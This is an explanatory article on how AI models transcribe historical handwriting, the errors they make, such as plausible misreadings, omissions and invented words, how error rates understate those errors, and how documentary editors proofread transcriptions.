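# Verifying AI research assistants that read handwritten and archival sources

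## What does an AI research assistant do with an archival document?

An AI research assistant finds the relevant pages in an archive, transcribes them, extracts facts from the text, and writes a report that cites documents to support its claims. Transcribing a document means reproducing its wording as typed text. Handwritten letters, court rolls, registers and notebooks have to be transcribed before anyone can search them or count what is in them. For a long time only people could transcribe handwriting, but handwritten text recognition (HTR) software, which converts images of handwriting into text, now does much of this work, as optical character recognition (OCR) has done for print for decades.

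These systems can process large numbers of documents. A post in the newsletter Generative History, *Where Do Stochastic Parrots Go When They Die?*, describes a project that turned about 24,000 pages of *Variety* magazine and managers' reports into about 150,000 database records on vaudeville acts. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) reports that a model read 41,212 scans from the archive of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in one overnight run, for about $39. Nobody has checked those transcriptions by hand against the scans. The overseer of such output is whoever must decide whether to rely on it, such as a historian, an archive or a funder.

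### One letter, from image to citation

A project at American University edits the letters of Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, US presidents between 1849 and 1853. Its director tried Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google released in November 2025, on the correspondence. According to American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), the model got most words right, but in one letter it read "Vetos" as "Votes", which drastically changed the meaning of a sentence about presidents rejecting bills from Congress. The director noticed the error, but an assistant working unsupervised could have carried on with it.

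The assistant first needs an image of the right page. Hufe, Griesshaber and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, describe an AI "co-historian" that they tested on printed sources. It looks for the relevant section by binary search, opening a page in the middle of the range, working out whether the section lies before or after it, and repeating this in the remaining half. It then shows the historian the first and last pages it proposes. A page missed at this stage leaves no visible gap in the finished text. The image may also be too poor to read. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, compared machine output for a printed register of US physicians with a manual transcription. They had to set aside 10 to 16% of the pages because the manual text was incomplete where the typists, working from poorer scans, could not read the page.

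Transcription is the next step, where "Vetos" became "Votes". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, sort wrong words by what a reader can do about them. Readers can easily correct a misspelled word, and a string of nonsense prompts them to check the manuscript. A wrong word that fits the sentence is more dangerous because nothing about it prompts a second look. "Votes" is such a word, since a letter about presidents and Congress could easily mention votes.

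Zhang and colleagues also saw a correction step produce plausible wrong words. In four lines of a difficult court case, their recognition model made ten errors, only one of which was a plausible wrong word. They then asked Gemini to correct the text without giving it the image. The corrected version had only four errors, but three of them were misleading.

Models can also leave text out or make it up. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, studied typewritten rather than handwritten Uruguayan documents on microfilm. They found that models added people to lists of names and filled unreadable patches with plausible words, despite an instruction to mark them as illegible. Omissions are also hard to spot. The Tsiolkovsky project publishes only files it has transcribed in full, because a partial transcription looks like a complete text, with nothing to show that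 its middle is missing. Transcriptions can also put pages in the wrong order. Cohen (2025), in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, used as a test a letter by the mathematician George Boole that begins on the right half of the sheet. The handwriting recognition platform Transkribus transcribed the left half first, while Gemini 3 Pro worked out the correct order.

The assistant extracts facts from the transcription, usually as fields in a record for sender, date, place and subject. The subject field for the presidential letter would now hold "votes in Congress". A historian who later searched the database for vetoes would not find the letter and would have no reason to suspect it was missing.

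Extraction adds its own errors. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) separates these from reading errors by giving a language model perfect transcriptions of pottery records. The model got 96.76% of fields right, compared with 99.53% for a set of fixed rules. When extraction started from machine-read text, overall accuracy was only a little over 87%, and misread digits often produced wrong but plausible values. Extraction also depends on layout. In the physicians' register, each town heading applies to every entry beneath it, so one misread heading puts all the doctors listed under it in the wrong town, even if the software reads their entries perfectly.

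The assistant then makes a claim. It might write that the correspondent was worried about votes in Congress, and a summary of twenty letters might repeat this as a theme. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, faced the same danger while building a chatbot for civil-rights archives in South Carolina. In their pilot tests, AI transcripts of handwritten documents were fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. The team kept its older, rougher OCR text instead, reasoning that "a loss of information is preferable to the fabrication of information". This choice is defensible for a system that will answer questions from the public, but it leaves many handwritten pages close to unusable.

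Last, the assistant cites its source. Some citations are invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots make up catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the example of a made-up *Journal of International Relief*. An archivist can catch these inventions by checking the catalogue. The citation for the "Votes" claim would pass that check, because the letter exists and the shelfmark is right. The letter also contains the sentence in question, with one word different. Such a citation may even do harm. Aydin and colleagues point to earlier research in which citations raised users' trust even when they were random.

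### How small the error looks

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate (CER). As Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlocking the Archives*, this is the number of corrections needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of characters to substitute, delete and insert, and $N$ is the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same measure counted in words.

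Suppose the passage around "Vetos" runs to 250 characters and 50 words. Correcting the misreading "Votes" to "Vetos" takes two substitutions, so the character error rate (CER) is 2/250, or 0.8%. One word in fifty is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 2%. Most people would call that an excellent transcription, but the claim drawn from it is false. Two invented misreadings of the same passage show how little these scores reflect the harm an error does.

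| Misreading | CER | WER | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Votes" for "Vetos" | 0.8% | 2% | Changes its subject |
| "Vetoes" for "Vetos" | 0.4% | 2% | Modernises a spelling |
| "Presidant" for "President" and "Congres" for "Congress" | 0.8% | 4% | None that a reader would notice for long |

The harmless pair of misspellings has the worst WER of the three. Gardella and colleagues found the same thing in real output, where models swapped one person or country for another while CER and WER barely changed. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) adds that two models with similar scores can make quite different kinds of error, so an overseer may not be able to choose between models by comparing their CERs.

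How much a given error rate matters also depends on the task. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, corrupted published texts of Greek papyri to exact error rates and ran several tasks on them. Software that sorted everyday documents from literature kept 90% of its performance at a CER of 20%, while software that dated the texts needed a CER of about 3%. Both tasks use the whole document, so a few wrong letters may not change the result, but even one wrong letter can undermine a claim that depends on a single word.

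### Records with many fields

Small error rates also add up when a record has many fields, as Dahl and colleagues note of directories. If each field is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a record of $n$ fields is entirely correct with probability $p^n$. At 98% accuracy per field, the probability for a ten-field record is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. In a database of 150,000 such records, about 27,000 would contain at least one mistake. For 95% of ten-field records to be entirely correct, each field would need to be correct about 99.5% of the time.

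Real errors are rarely independent. The share of error-free records could range from 80%, if no record had more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same few records. So 82% is close to the worst case, and a collection whose errors are concentrated on a few damaged pages will have a higher share.

Accuracy also varies widely between fields, which an average doesn't show. In Hufe and colleagues' test on printed sources, extracted values exactly matched the human ones for 99.9% of patent numbers, but for only about 5% of personal titles in French trade directories, which often print titles as small symbols. That weakness wouldn't matter to a historian counting patents, but it would leave one studying who held which honours with almost no usable data.

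### Why nobody looks

In principle anyone could open the image of the letter and see "Vetos", but for much archival material very few people can make that kind of check. Zhang and colleagues note that eleven million pages of English legal manuscripts are online and that only a few dozen scholars in the world can use them. Repushko and Chepel report that under a tenth of the excavated Greek papyri have appeared in an edition, and that each edition takes weeks or months of expert work.

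Distance is another obstacle. Cohen once spent a month in Cork reading Boole's papers, and observes that historians now mostly photograph documents on quick trips and read them at home. This helps, but someone still has to travel to the archive when a photograph is unclear.

Checking a transcription also takes time. Two of Zhang's co-authors needed at least an hour to transcribe a case of about fifteen lines, and another fifteen minutes to check it. At that rate, four checks would take as long as the transcription itself. Documentary editors, who publish historical texts for others to rely on, do check repeatedly. In a project at American University, at least two people go over each letter, at least four times in all. The project's director expects that starting with an AI draft will save no time overall, because each person must still examine each document.

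Cheap transcription widens this gap. Humphries and colleagues report that student assistants transcribe five to seven pages a day and that commercial services charge $6 to $12 a page. If each Tsiolkovsky scan counts as one page, a student would need at least 5,800 working days to transcribe what the model read overnight, and a commercial service would charge at least $247,000. Even if checking took a quarter of that effort, it would cost far more than the $39 spent on the reading.

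Readers tend to use the typed text instead of the manuscript. The director of the Taylor and Fillmore project expects the edition to be used for a century or more, and expects few of its readers to ever look at the originals. An error left in the typed version will probably stay there.

### What to compare the output with

Calculating the character error rate (CER) requires a correct text to compare against. Ground truth is a text or value that researchers accept as correct and score output against. Researchers usually have a reference transcription, which is a human transcription used for comparison and may contain errors. Humphries and colleagues point out that historians and their assistants rarely produce error-free text, and that professional services guarantee only 99% accuracy, and only when the images and handwriting are clear.

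Even careful people can transcribe the same page differently. For *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, two people independently transcribed the first page of each of four manuscripts. Their versions differed by a character error rate (CER) of 2.6% and a word error rate (WER) of 11.7%, and the WER reached 20.5% on the hardest page. A model with a CER of 2.6% against one of these transcriptions would be about as close to it as the other person's was, and a reader could not tell from the score alone whose readings were right.

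A dataset of medieval chant, which is music notation rather than text, gives an idea of how often the reference transcription is wrong. *From Volpiano to Pixels* (2026) compares its ground truth with another transcription of the same manuscript. The two differed in 357 of 1,519 matched lines of music, and an expert checked 39 of the differences against the manuscript images. The other transcription was wrong in 26 cases, the ground truth in 10, and both in 3. The ground truth was therefore wrong in a third of the checked cases. If that rate holds for the other differences, it was wrong in very roughly 8% of all matched lines. That figure excludes mistakes that both transcriptions share, because the comparison could not detect them.

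Errors in a reference can make a machine look worse than it is. Hufe and colleagues' system returned 144 entries from the French directories that were missing from the human ground truth, so each was scored as a mistake. When the researchers checked the pages, they found that most were real entries the human annotators had missed. Modernised spelling in a reference can also lower the score. The Tsiolkovsky project scores some files against published editions in modern Russian spelling, so a faithful reading of the manuscript counts as an error unless the project first converts the old spellings. Reference errors can also make a machine look better than it is. If a tired student had also typed "Votes", the model's "Votes" would have earned a perfect score.

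Aydin and colleagues remark that the notion of ground truth is foreign to professional historians, who expect several accounts of an event to be true at once. The wording of a page is a narrower question, and most words have one correct reading, but some remain uncertain. Gemini offered "Davis", "Davin" and "Savin" for one name in Boole's letter, and a reference transcription might also have to list several readings.

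Someone overseeing a large collection normally has no ground truth, and often no reference transcription either. Transcribing the whole collection by hand would produce a reference, but it would take the work the assistant was meant to save, and the reference would contain new human errors. The overseer has the page images, the assistant's output and a limited number of hours from people who can read the handwriting, and must judge from these how far to trust the assistant's work.

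## How well do AI models read old handwriting, and what do they still get wrong?

An overseer who has no correct transcription of a collection can still look at how AI models did on other documents that have one. On English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries, the best result covered here is about 96% of words exactly right. Models do far worse on older scripts, crowded pages and unfamiliar symbols. Even on the easy pages, a reader would miss some of the remaining errors.

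### English letters and legal papers

Humphries and colleagues have tested several generations of models on the same fifty pages of handwriting, which they assembled in 2024. The pages come from letters, diaries, memoranda and legal papers written between 1761 and 1827, and contain 9,911 words in 33 different hands. Thirteen were captured on black-and-white microfilm, and eleven with phones or similar cameras. The team chose pages that, as far as they knew, had never been online. A model trained on a transcription can reproduce it instead of reading the page, which inflates its score. When the team tried well-known digitised collections, Gemini 1.5 Pro often refused to transcribe a page and returned "recitation" as the reason, Google's signal that the output may match the model's training data.

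The researchers made the reference transcription by correcting a draft from Transkribus, so any error they missed in the draft would have counted in Transkribus's favour. They ran each model over the fifty pages ten times. A strict score counted every difference in spelling, capitals or punctuation, while a looser score ignored capitals, punctuation and corrections to the writer's spelling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a strict word error rate of 15.9%, or about one word in six.

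A year later, Humphries and Leddy tested Gemini 3 Pro on fifty documents of the same kind, about 10,000 words in all. Humphries reported in Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* that the model had a strict CER of 1.67% and WER of 4.42%. Not counting differences in capitalization and punctuation, the rates were 0.69% and 1.33%.

| Model | Year of test | Strict CER | Strict WER |
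|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 8.5% | 18.8% |
| Transkribus (its strongest general model) | 2024 | 8.0% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 7.3% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI's model | 2025 | 16.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.7% | 4.4% |

Only the strict scores are comparable across years, because the rules for the looser score changed. The later rules still count a corrected spelling as an error.

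Humphries calls handwriting recognition "solved" for English texts, meaning that Gemini's error rates match those of the best human transcribers. The human figures come from typists copying typewritten text, with an average character error rate of 0.95% for experienced typists and 3.2% for novices. People reading handwriting would presumably make more mistakes, so the claim is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include human error rates on the fifty test documents.

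Transcription described as "solved" still contains enough errors to concern an overseer. In a follow-up post, Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries counted 139 wrong words in 10,060, or nearly three a page, excluding errors in capitalization and punctuation. The earlier post attributes 6% of Gemini's errors to names and numbers. If that share refers to the strict count of roughly 440 wrong words, the fifty pages contained about 26 wrong names and numbers, or about one every two pages. Those errors would hardly affect someone searching the text for a theme, but they would affect someone building a database of people and dates.

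The scores also depend on settings. Gemini did best when Humphries and Leddy set its "thinking", the extra text a model generates while working towards an answer, to the lowest level, where its scores were up to 75% better than at higher levels. Humphries suspects that longer thinking leads a model to replace a correct first reading with a wrong one. He also warns that the version in Google's consumer app behaves very differently from the one he tested through Google's programming interface. According to a reader's comment under the follow-up post, Google has since shut down the version he tested. If so, a project starting now would have to use a different model and would need evidence that it reads as well.

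### Older scripts, other languages and difficult pages

Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, dispute that text recognition is solved. They tested models on 453 images from 17 existing datasets in 29 languages, and 63% of the images were handwritten. Most of the general-purpose models received the same one-line instruction and ran at their default settings. The scoring ignored capitalization and line breaks. On the handwritten images, the character error rate was 28.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 31.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 59.5% for GPT-5.1.

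These averages combine material that the models read well with material they could barely read at all:

| Handwritten material | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| English archival pages | 4.3% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| French personal writings, 1914–1918 | 5.4% | 12.3% | 25.8% |
| Latin books of hours, Middle Ages | 7.4% | 11.7% | 52.6% |
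| Norwegian letters and diaries, 19th–20th century | 8.3% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| Spanish parish marriage records, 17th century | 20.6% | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.8% |

Most rows are based on about ten images, so small gaps between models mean little. Still, the table agrees with Humphries's results where the material is similar. Opus 4.5 had a CER of 4.3% on his pages and 3.6% on the English archival pages in the table. Gemini did somewhat worse than in his test, perhaps because Boillet and colleagues left its thinking mode on.

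Some of the very high figures may reflect problems other than misread characters. CER compares two texts in order, so a model that reads two columns perfectly but puts the second one first gets a high CER. CER can also exceed 100%, because every surplus character counts as an error. One of the smaller models, from the French company Mistral, reached 904% on handwritten Chinese pages, meaning it produced at least eight surplus characters for every real one. An overseer would spot that at once, but errors in a marriage register transcribed with a CER of 20% are harder to spot because much of the text will look usable.

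Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, tested eight models from October 2024 on English, French, German and Italian. They concluded that the models favour English, but their figures suggest that the age of the handwriting matters at least as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a character error rate (CER) of 1.75% on modern English and 1.63% on modern French, but 11% on English manuscripts of the 18th and 19th centuries, 21% on 18th-century Italian and 71% on the German administrative records. The test included no modern German or Italian, so it cannot separate the effect of language from that of script. In METATR, Gemini also had a lower CER on the French wartime writings (5.4%) than on a mixed set of printed and handwritten English pages (23.3%).

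The German records allow a rough comparison over time, because both teams drew on the same dataset, though they tested different samples of pages. Claude's error rate fell from 71% with the 2024 model to 49% with Opus 4.5, which is still too high for the output to be useful as a transcription.

These datasets have been public for years, so the models may be reciting memorised text rather than reading the pages, as Humphries worried. Crosilla and colleagues tested this by hiding three words on each of 100 pages and asking the models to supply them from the text alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27 of the 300 words and GPT-4o got 17. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had not memorised the pages. The check is reasonable, but it would not detect a model that had learned a particular hand from the images without memorising the words.

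The worst results come from land records in Bangladesh that give each owner's share in an old fraction system, where sixteen *ana* make a whole plot. The symbols have no standard font support, so models have had little chance to learn them. In *KhatianDoc*, Hasan, Ratul and colleagues (2026) collected 107 of these handwritten records, transcribed them by hand, and had a lawyer check every entry. They showed six models 95 small images of the symbols. The CERs ranged from 77% to 97%, and no model read more than one image without error. Models tended to replace the unfamiliar symbols with familiar ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, wrote the Bengali rupee mark for 11 of the 95 images.

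The researchers also asked 300 questions about the records, 118 of which none of the six models answered correctly. Reading was only part of the problem. When the models received the symbols as typed text, along with the rule for converting them to decimals, every model that returned numbers did worse than always guessing the average would have. All six were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini, so the study is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do. It does show that a model can return a precise-looking value, with no sign of doubt, for a legal share it cannot read.

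### Kinds of error

The most common error on easy pages is *normalisation*, where the model changes the source's spelling, punctuation or capitals to a modern or expected form. Generative History classifies 61% of Gemini's errors as normalisation. Humphries was more struck by how rarely this happened, and estimated that the model kept the writer's odd spellings and capitals 99% of the time. Models can also normalise inconsistently. On the Uruguayan documents, Gardella and colleagues saw one model correct the misspelling "avejas" but keep "permamentes", where the typist had meant "permanentes". An overseer who finds one misspelling preserved therefore can't assume that the model has preserved the rest. Normalisation is mostly harmless for a historian of events, but it removes the evidence needed by someone studying how people spelled.

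Substituted names do more damage. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, transcribed records of 15th-century English lawsuits, written in heavily abbreviated Latin in a script called court hand. Specialised HTR software read each page, then a language model corrected that reading against the image, expanded the abbreviations and revised the names. Isom compared the results for four cases with a scholarly edition and found word error rates between 2% and about 6%. In one case, the surname "Elryngton" became "Baryngton", which put a different family into the lawsuit. The guess was sensible because capital B and E look alike in this hand. In another case, Ewan Barlawe became Bartholomew Barlawe.

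Dates, places and times went wrong as well. In the "Baryngton" abduction case, the output dated the opening memorandum to Hilary, a legal term, where the edition has 17 November. It also moved the abduction from Hunnesdon to Kenyngton and from ten o'clock to twelve. Some of these differences may not be software errors, because the edition abridges the record and Isom thinks the machine's version is more faithful to the manuscript in at least one place. But a reader with only the machine's text would have had no hint that any of these facts were in doubt.

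Misreading ordinary words can change the substance of a record too. One error turned a dispute over the detention of a single bullock (*unius boviculi*) into one over goods (*bonorum*). In the case with the lowest error rate, seven wrong words in 358, a butt of wine called "Romney" became one called "Fower". Isom scored that case leniently, not counting a wrong name as an error if the model had listed the right one among its alternatives.

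Models omit anything from a word to most of a page. Gardella and colleagues found that models skipped the beginning, middle or end of a document. Sometimes a model started well and then kept repeating the same fragment, often after a long row of dots on the page. A reader commenting on Humphries's post found that Gemini could also skip whole lines, an error Humphries had not listed.

The last kind of error is invented text, and one of Isom's examples shows how it can arise. The manuscript names a defendant, William Hyotte. The HTR software garbled his surname as "exyote", and the language model changed this to *ex post*, Latin for "afterwards". The sentence still reads as Latin, but the surname is gone. Gardella and colleagues gave several models the same unreadable patch of microfilm, and the models filled it with different words. This suggests the words were invented, since models reading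 them from the page should tend to agree.

### Why the errors read so well

A language model writes a transcription piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the image and the text so far. As a simplification, it weighs two things:

$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{image, context}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{reading}) \times P(\text{reading} \mid \text{context})$$

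The first factor on the right is how well a reading fits the ink, and the second is how likely those words are in that place, based on the model's training data. Models don't explicitly multiply the two, but this calculation accounts for most of the errors above.

Suppose a manuscript contains the phrase "Antient history", in an old spelling. The ink favours "Antient" over "Ancient" by 20 to 1, but the model's training favours "Ancient" by 100 to 1. Combining these gives odds of 5 to 1 for "Ancient", so the model modernises a word that was perfectly legible. Where the ink is unreadable, the model relies on training alone and writes whatever usually comes next. Training gives little help with a name or a year. Humphries points out that a model can't determine whether a writer meant 1765 or 1766 unless the entry belongs to a journal whose dates run in order. If the last digit is smudged, the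 choice is close to a coin toss, and either year will look plausible in the transcription.

Software that recognises letters mainly by their shape makes more visible errors. It may read "furrs" as "furr5", which no reader or spellchecker would accept. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* compares the two approaches on about 10,000 lines from printed English books of the 18th century. It tests TrOCR, a model designed for text recognition, and Qwen, a general model that handles both images and language. The researchers trained both further on old print. Qwen made fewer errors (a CER of 0.60% against 1.05%), but it turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", and "Groans of the Britains" into "Gentleman of the Britains". TrOCR was more likely to produce non-words, such as "summened" for "summoned" and "Celteze" for "Celtæ".

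Many of TrOCR's errors were also real words, such as "incapable" for "inequality", and the overall share of real-word errors did not clearly separate the two systems. They differed more in how the errors came about, as Qwen more often put in a plausible word where the ink was unclear. The researchers suggest that the lower error rate may still make a model like Qwen the better choice, provided its users know about this tendency and watch for it. That seems right for an editor who checks every line against the page. An overseer who will see only a few pages has less reason to prefer fewer errors if the remaining ones are harder to find.

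Experience checking human copyists' work doesn't help much either. In a study of typists that Humphries cites, 68% of errors were mechanical slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key. These slips usually produce non-words. A proofreader trained on human typing will look for such mistakes, but Gemini hardly ever makes them.

### Correction by a language model

Having a model check the transcription can reduce errors, but in 2024 this worked well only when the text came from a different system. When Humphries and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the page images along with Transkribus's output, the strict WER fell from 19.7% to 9.0%. When they asked models to correct their own transcriptions, the scores changed by only about 1%, and GPT-4o's got slightly worse. They attribute this to a model assigning high probability to the same mistakes it made the first time.

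Crosilla and colleagues had each model review its own transcription three times with the image in view. On modern English, GPT-4o's character error rate fell from 1.75% to 1.39%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 1.75% to 8.55%. No model improved consistently across the datasets.

Correction without the image is riskier. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) used a small model to correct text extracted from modern Spanish books and articles about the Visigoths. These sources were printed, and the model had no access to the page images. Correction lowered the overall accuracy of all five systems tested. The best, Marker, fell from 98.7% of characters correct to 82.8%, even though the model was instructed to leave the content unchanged. A larger model with access to the images would probably have done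 less harm.

In Generative History's follow-up, Humphries reports that even recent models, when asked to correct one another's transcriptions, tend to introduce as many errors as they remove. This can happen when a draft is already accurate, because there are few errors left to fix and many correct words to spoil. For example, if a corrector fixes half of the wrong words and spoils one correct word in 200, then in a draft with 20 wrong words per hundred, it removes ten errors and adds 0.4. With the same rates, in a draft with one wrong word per hundred, it removes half an error and adds about half an error.

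Correction also changes which errors remain. It can remove nonsense words that would have prompted a reader to check the manuscript, as when the language model in Isom's study replaced "exyote" with *ex post*. An overseer who receives "corrected" text should therefore ask for the uncorrected version too, since the places where the two differ are worth checking.

### Have models stopped inventing text?

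Humphries found no *hallucinations* (insertions or replacements that do not derive from the text on the page) in Gemini's output. Gardella and colleagues found models adding names to lists and swapping one person or country for another. Both reports date from about the past thirteen months, and an overseer needs to know which result to expect from a new collection.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a hallucination. Humphries found about 20 words in 10,040 that had been replaced with other real words, such as "in" for "on" and "these" for "those", and he counts them as spelling errors. Gardella and colleagues call an error a hallucination if it is plausible but has no support in the image or contradicts it, which could include some of those 20. Humphries also writes in his follow-up that no error changed the meaning of the text, but the errors he lists include misread dates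 and numbers, and a wrong year changes the meaning of a record.

His sample is also small for ruling out rare cases of invented text. At the settings he used, Gemini transcribes a page almost identically each time, so running it ten times on the same fifty pages adds little to running it once. If Gemini invented text on one page in twenty of a larger collection, a random sample of fifty pages would include none of those pages about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). The result is good evidence that Gemini seldom invents text on pages like these, but it can't show that the rate is negligible across tens of thousands of pages.

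Gardella and colleagues describe failures in a set of 175 images but do not count them, so readers cannot tell how many pages were spoiled by an invented name. Their scores do show that the errors were concentrated in a few pages. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the best median character error rate (CER), 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%. For example, if nine pages in ten had a CER of 2% and the tenth had 94%, the mean would be about 11%. With reasoning turned off, the same model had a slightly worse median but a better mean, 9.19%. An overseer who checked only a handful of typical pages would see a CER of about 2% and approve the whole set, including the badly misread pages.

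Language is the least likely explanation for the difference between the two reports. Spanish is among the most widely written languages, and in METATR's mixed sets of historical pages, Gemini's CER was 15.3% on Spanish and 23.3% on English. An earlier Qwen model did about equally badly on both. However, Gardella and colleagues noticed that one system, Surya, tended to read unclear Spanish words as English ones.

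The condition of the documents explains more. The Uruguayan scans contain only pure black and pure white, with heavy noise, and models filled the worst patches, which hold no readable text, with plausible words. Thirteen of the fifty pages in Humphries's 2024 set came from microfilm, so microfilm alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. Poor condition also can't explain the swapped names and countries, because the typing was clearly legible in most of those cases.

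The choice of model probably matters most for errors on legible text. Because the archive is sensitive, Gardella and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own machines, which are generally smaller than commercial ones. Commercial models can also differ widely from one another. On Humphries's pages, OpenAI's model had ten times Gemini's character error rate. Boillet and colleagues looked for hallucinations on five handwritten documents. They found one from GPT-5.1 and none from Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or several small open models, but five documents are too few to rank the models.

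The two studies differ in language, condition and model, so this remains a judgement. It would be easy to test directly, because the 175 Uruguayan images are public and somebody could run them through the leading commercial models and count the invented names. Until then, Humphries's finding is a reasonable guide for legible English pages read by the model he used. It is little help to archives of police files, medical records or human-rights investigations that cannot send their images to an outside company. Those archives may have to rely on the kind of model that swapped the names, even though a wrong name could do the most harm in their documents.

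## How do documentary editors check a transcription?

Documentary editors publish letters, diaries and official papers for people who will never visit the archive. They have no correct text to compare a transcription with, so they check it against the manuscript several times, with more than one reader. In the method they trust most, one person reads the manuscript aloud while another follows the typed text. Someone checking AI output can use parts of this routine, but other parts only work for a few hundred letters, not tens of thousands of pages.

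### What readers rely on

Mary-Jo Kline and Susan Perdue describe American practice in *A Guide to Documentary Editing*, now in its third edition. In the opening chapter, online as University of Virginia Press' *Initiating an Editorial Project*, they call for a "verified, trustworthy text" that reaches far more people than could see the originals. Because those people will quote the edition and build arguments on it, they ask editors in a later chapter, University of Virginia Press' *The Conventions of Textual Treatment*, to present what the author wrote, not what the author might have written after revision. Even an editor who knows how a writer usually spelled a word should not correct the one letter in which the spelling differs.

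A language model that normalises spelling breaks this rule, because it replaces legible spellings with more usual ones. Editors also use context, but only to interpret ambiguous marks. University of Virginia Press' *Transcribing the Source Text* describes the handwriting of the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, which makes every word beginning with "th" look capitalised. Her editors compared it with letters she had typed and concluded that she didn't intend most of those capitals. They kept the capital in "Doctor" because she always used one. They based these decisions on Sanger's own writing, and the guide tells editors to keep a record of such decisions. A model that changes "Antient" to "Ancient" is relying on patterns in other people's writing, and its transcription contains no record of the change.

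### Reading aloud from the source

*From Transcriptions to Editorial Texts*, a University of Virginia Press chapter on checking, describes oral proofreading, in which a senior editor reads the manuscript aloud, including every punctuation mark, while a colleague follows the transcription. If the edition keeps old spellings, the editor reads letter by letter.

With the presidential letter that Gemini misread, an editor reading aloud from the manuscript would say "Vetos", and a colleague following the typescript would see "Votes" and stop. The editor would then check the ink again, having already read the word once without knowing what the transcription said. An editor comparing the two texts side by side might have "Votes" in mind before looking at the handwriting, and "Votes" fits the sentence. The guide recommends reading aloud for this reason, even when editors are checking their own transcriptions.

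Reading aloud can miss spelling errors. "Their" and "there" sound alike, and a fluent reader may correct a misspelling while speaking it, which is presumably why editors of old-spelling editions go letter by letter. Software could easily read an AI transcription aloud while a person looks at the manuscript, but this would remove the method's benefit because the person would hear the proposed reading while looking.

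The alternative is *visual collation*, in which one person compares the two texts by eye. Editors put a ruler under the current line in each, because it is easy to skip a line when looking back and forth. The University of Virginia Press guide describes this as more tiring and less accurate than working in teams, though the difference may be smaller for printed sources, where there is less to interpret. It says "no one denies" the advantage of teams, but gives no error counts for either method, so the ranking rests on editors' experience.

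Small projects can record the reading so that a colleague can check the transcription against the recording later. Several people can check against the same recording, which the guide calls "semi-independent" proofreading. Their checks are only partly independent because any mistake the reader made would affect all of them.

### Originals, late readings and records

Editors mostly work from scans or photocopies, and the University of Virginia Press guide uses *verification* to mean checking a transcription against the original document. Originals can show things that copies don't, such as faded ink that editors sometimes bring up with ultraviolet light. The Modern Language Association's Committee on Scholarly Editions, which certifies editions, requires verification. According to the guide, this is often impractical, and editors who skip it should tell readers so in the introduction. Similarly,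 a person who checks an AI transcription only against the scan the model used can't recover a word that the scan doesn't show.

The guide also calls for at least one proofreading against the source as late as possible before the text is formatted for print. It says a check straight after transcription is "markedly less accurate" than one made weeks or months later. Editors get better at reading a person's handwriting over time, and their research for the notes helps them follow the content. For example, an editor who has since read about a quarrel over presidential vetoes is more likely to question whether "Votes" was transcribed correctly.

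Editors should enter every change in a *record of corrections*, noting what changed, who changed it and when. Projects also log who transcribed each document, and keep a proofread copy of the transcription from before any editorial changes. According to the first chapter of the University of Virginia Press guide, even the most careful proofreading scheme is "useless" without these records, because nobody could tell which documents had been proofread.

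The log should cover software too, as a case from the Library of Virginia shows. The library asks volunteers to copy documents exactly. Staff reviewing transcriptions of army separation notices from the Second World War found abbreviations such as "co." and "va" written out in full, and the first words of many sentences missing. They took this as an example of how AI handles historical documents. If a log records which person or program produced each page, reviewers who find a pattern like this can check everything else from the same source, rather than relying on noticing the pattern again.

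### Four examinations of one letter

The Taylor and Fillmore project at American University follows a fixed sequence for each letter, which its director sets out in American University's article on Gemini:

1. A student intern or one of the two editors types the transcription, then proofreads it against the manuscript.
2. An editor who did not transcribe the letter proofreads it again.
3. The other editor proofreads it once more.
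4. The director, who is one of the two editors, settles any remaining doubts and disagreements.

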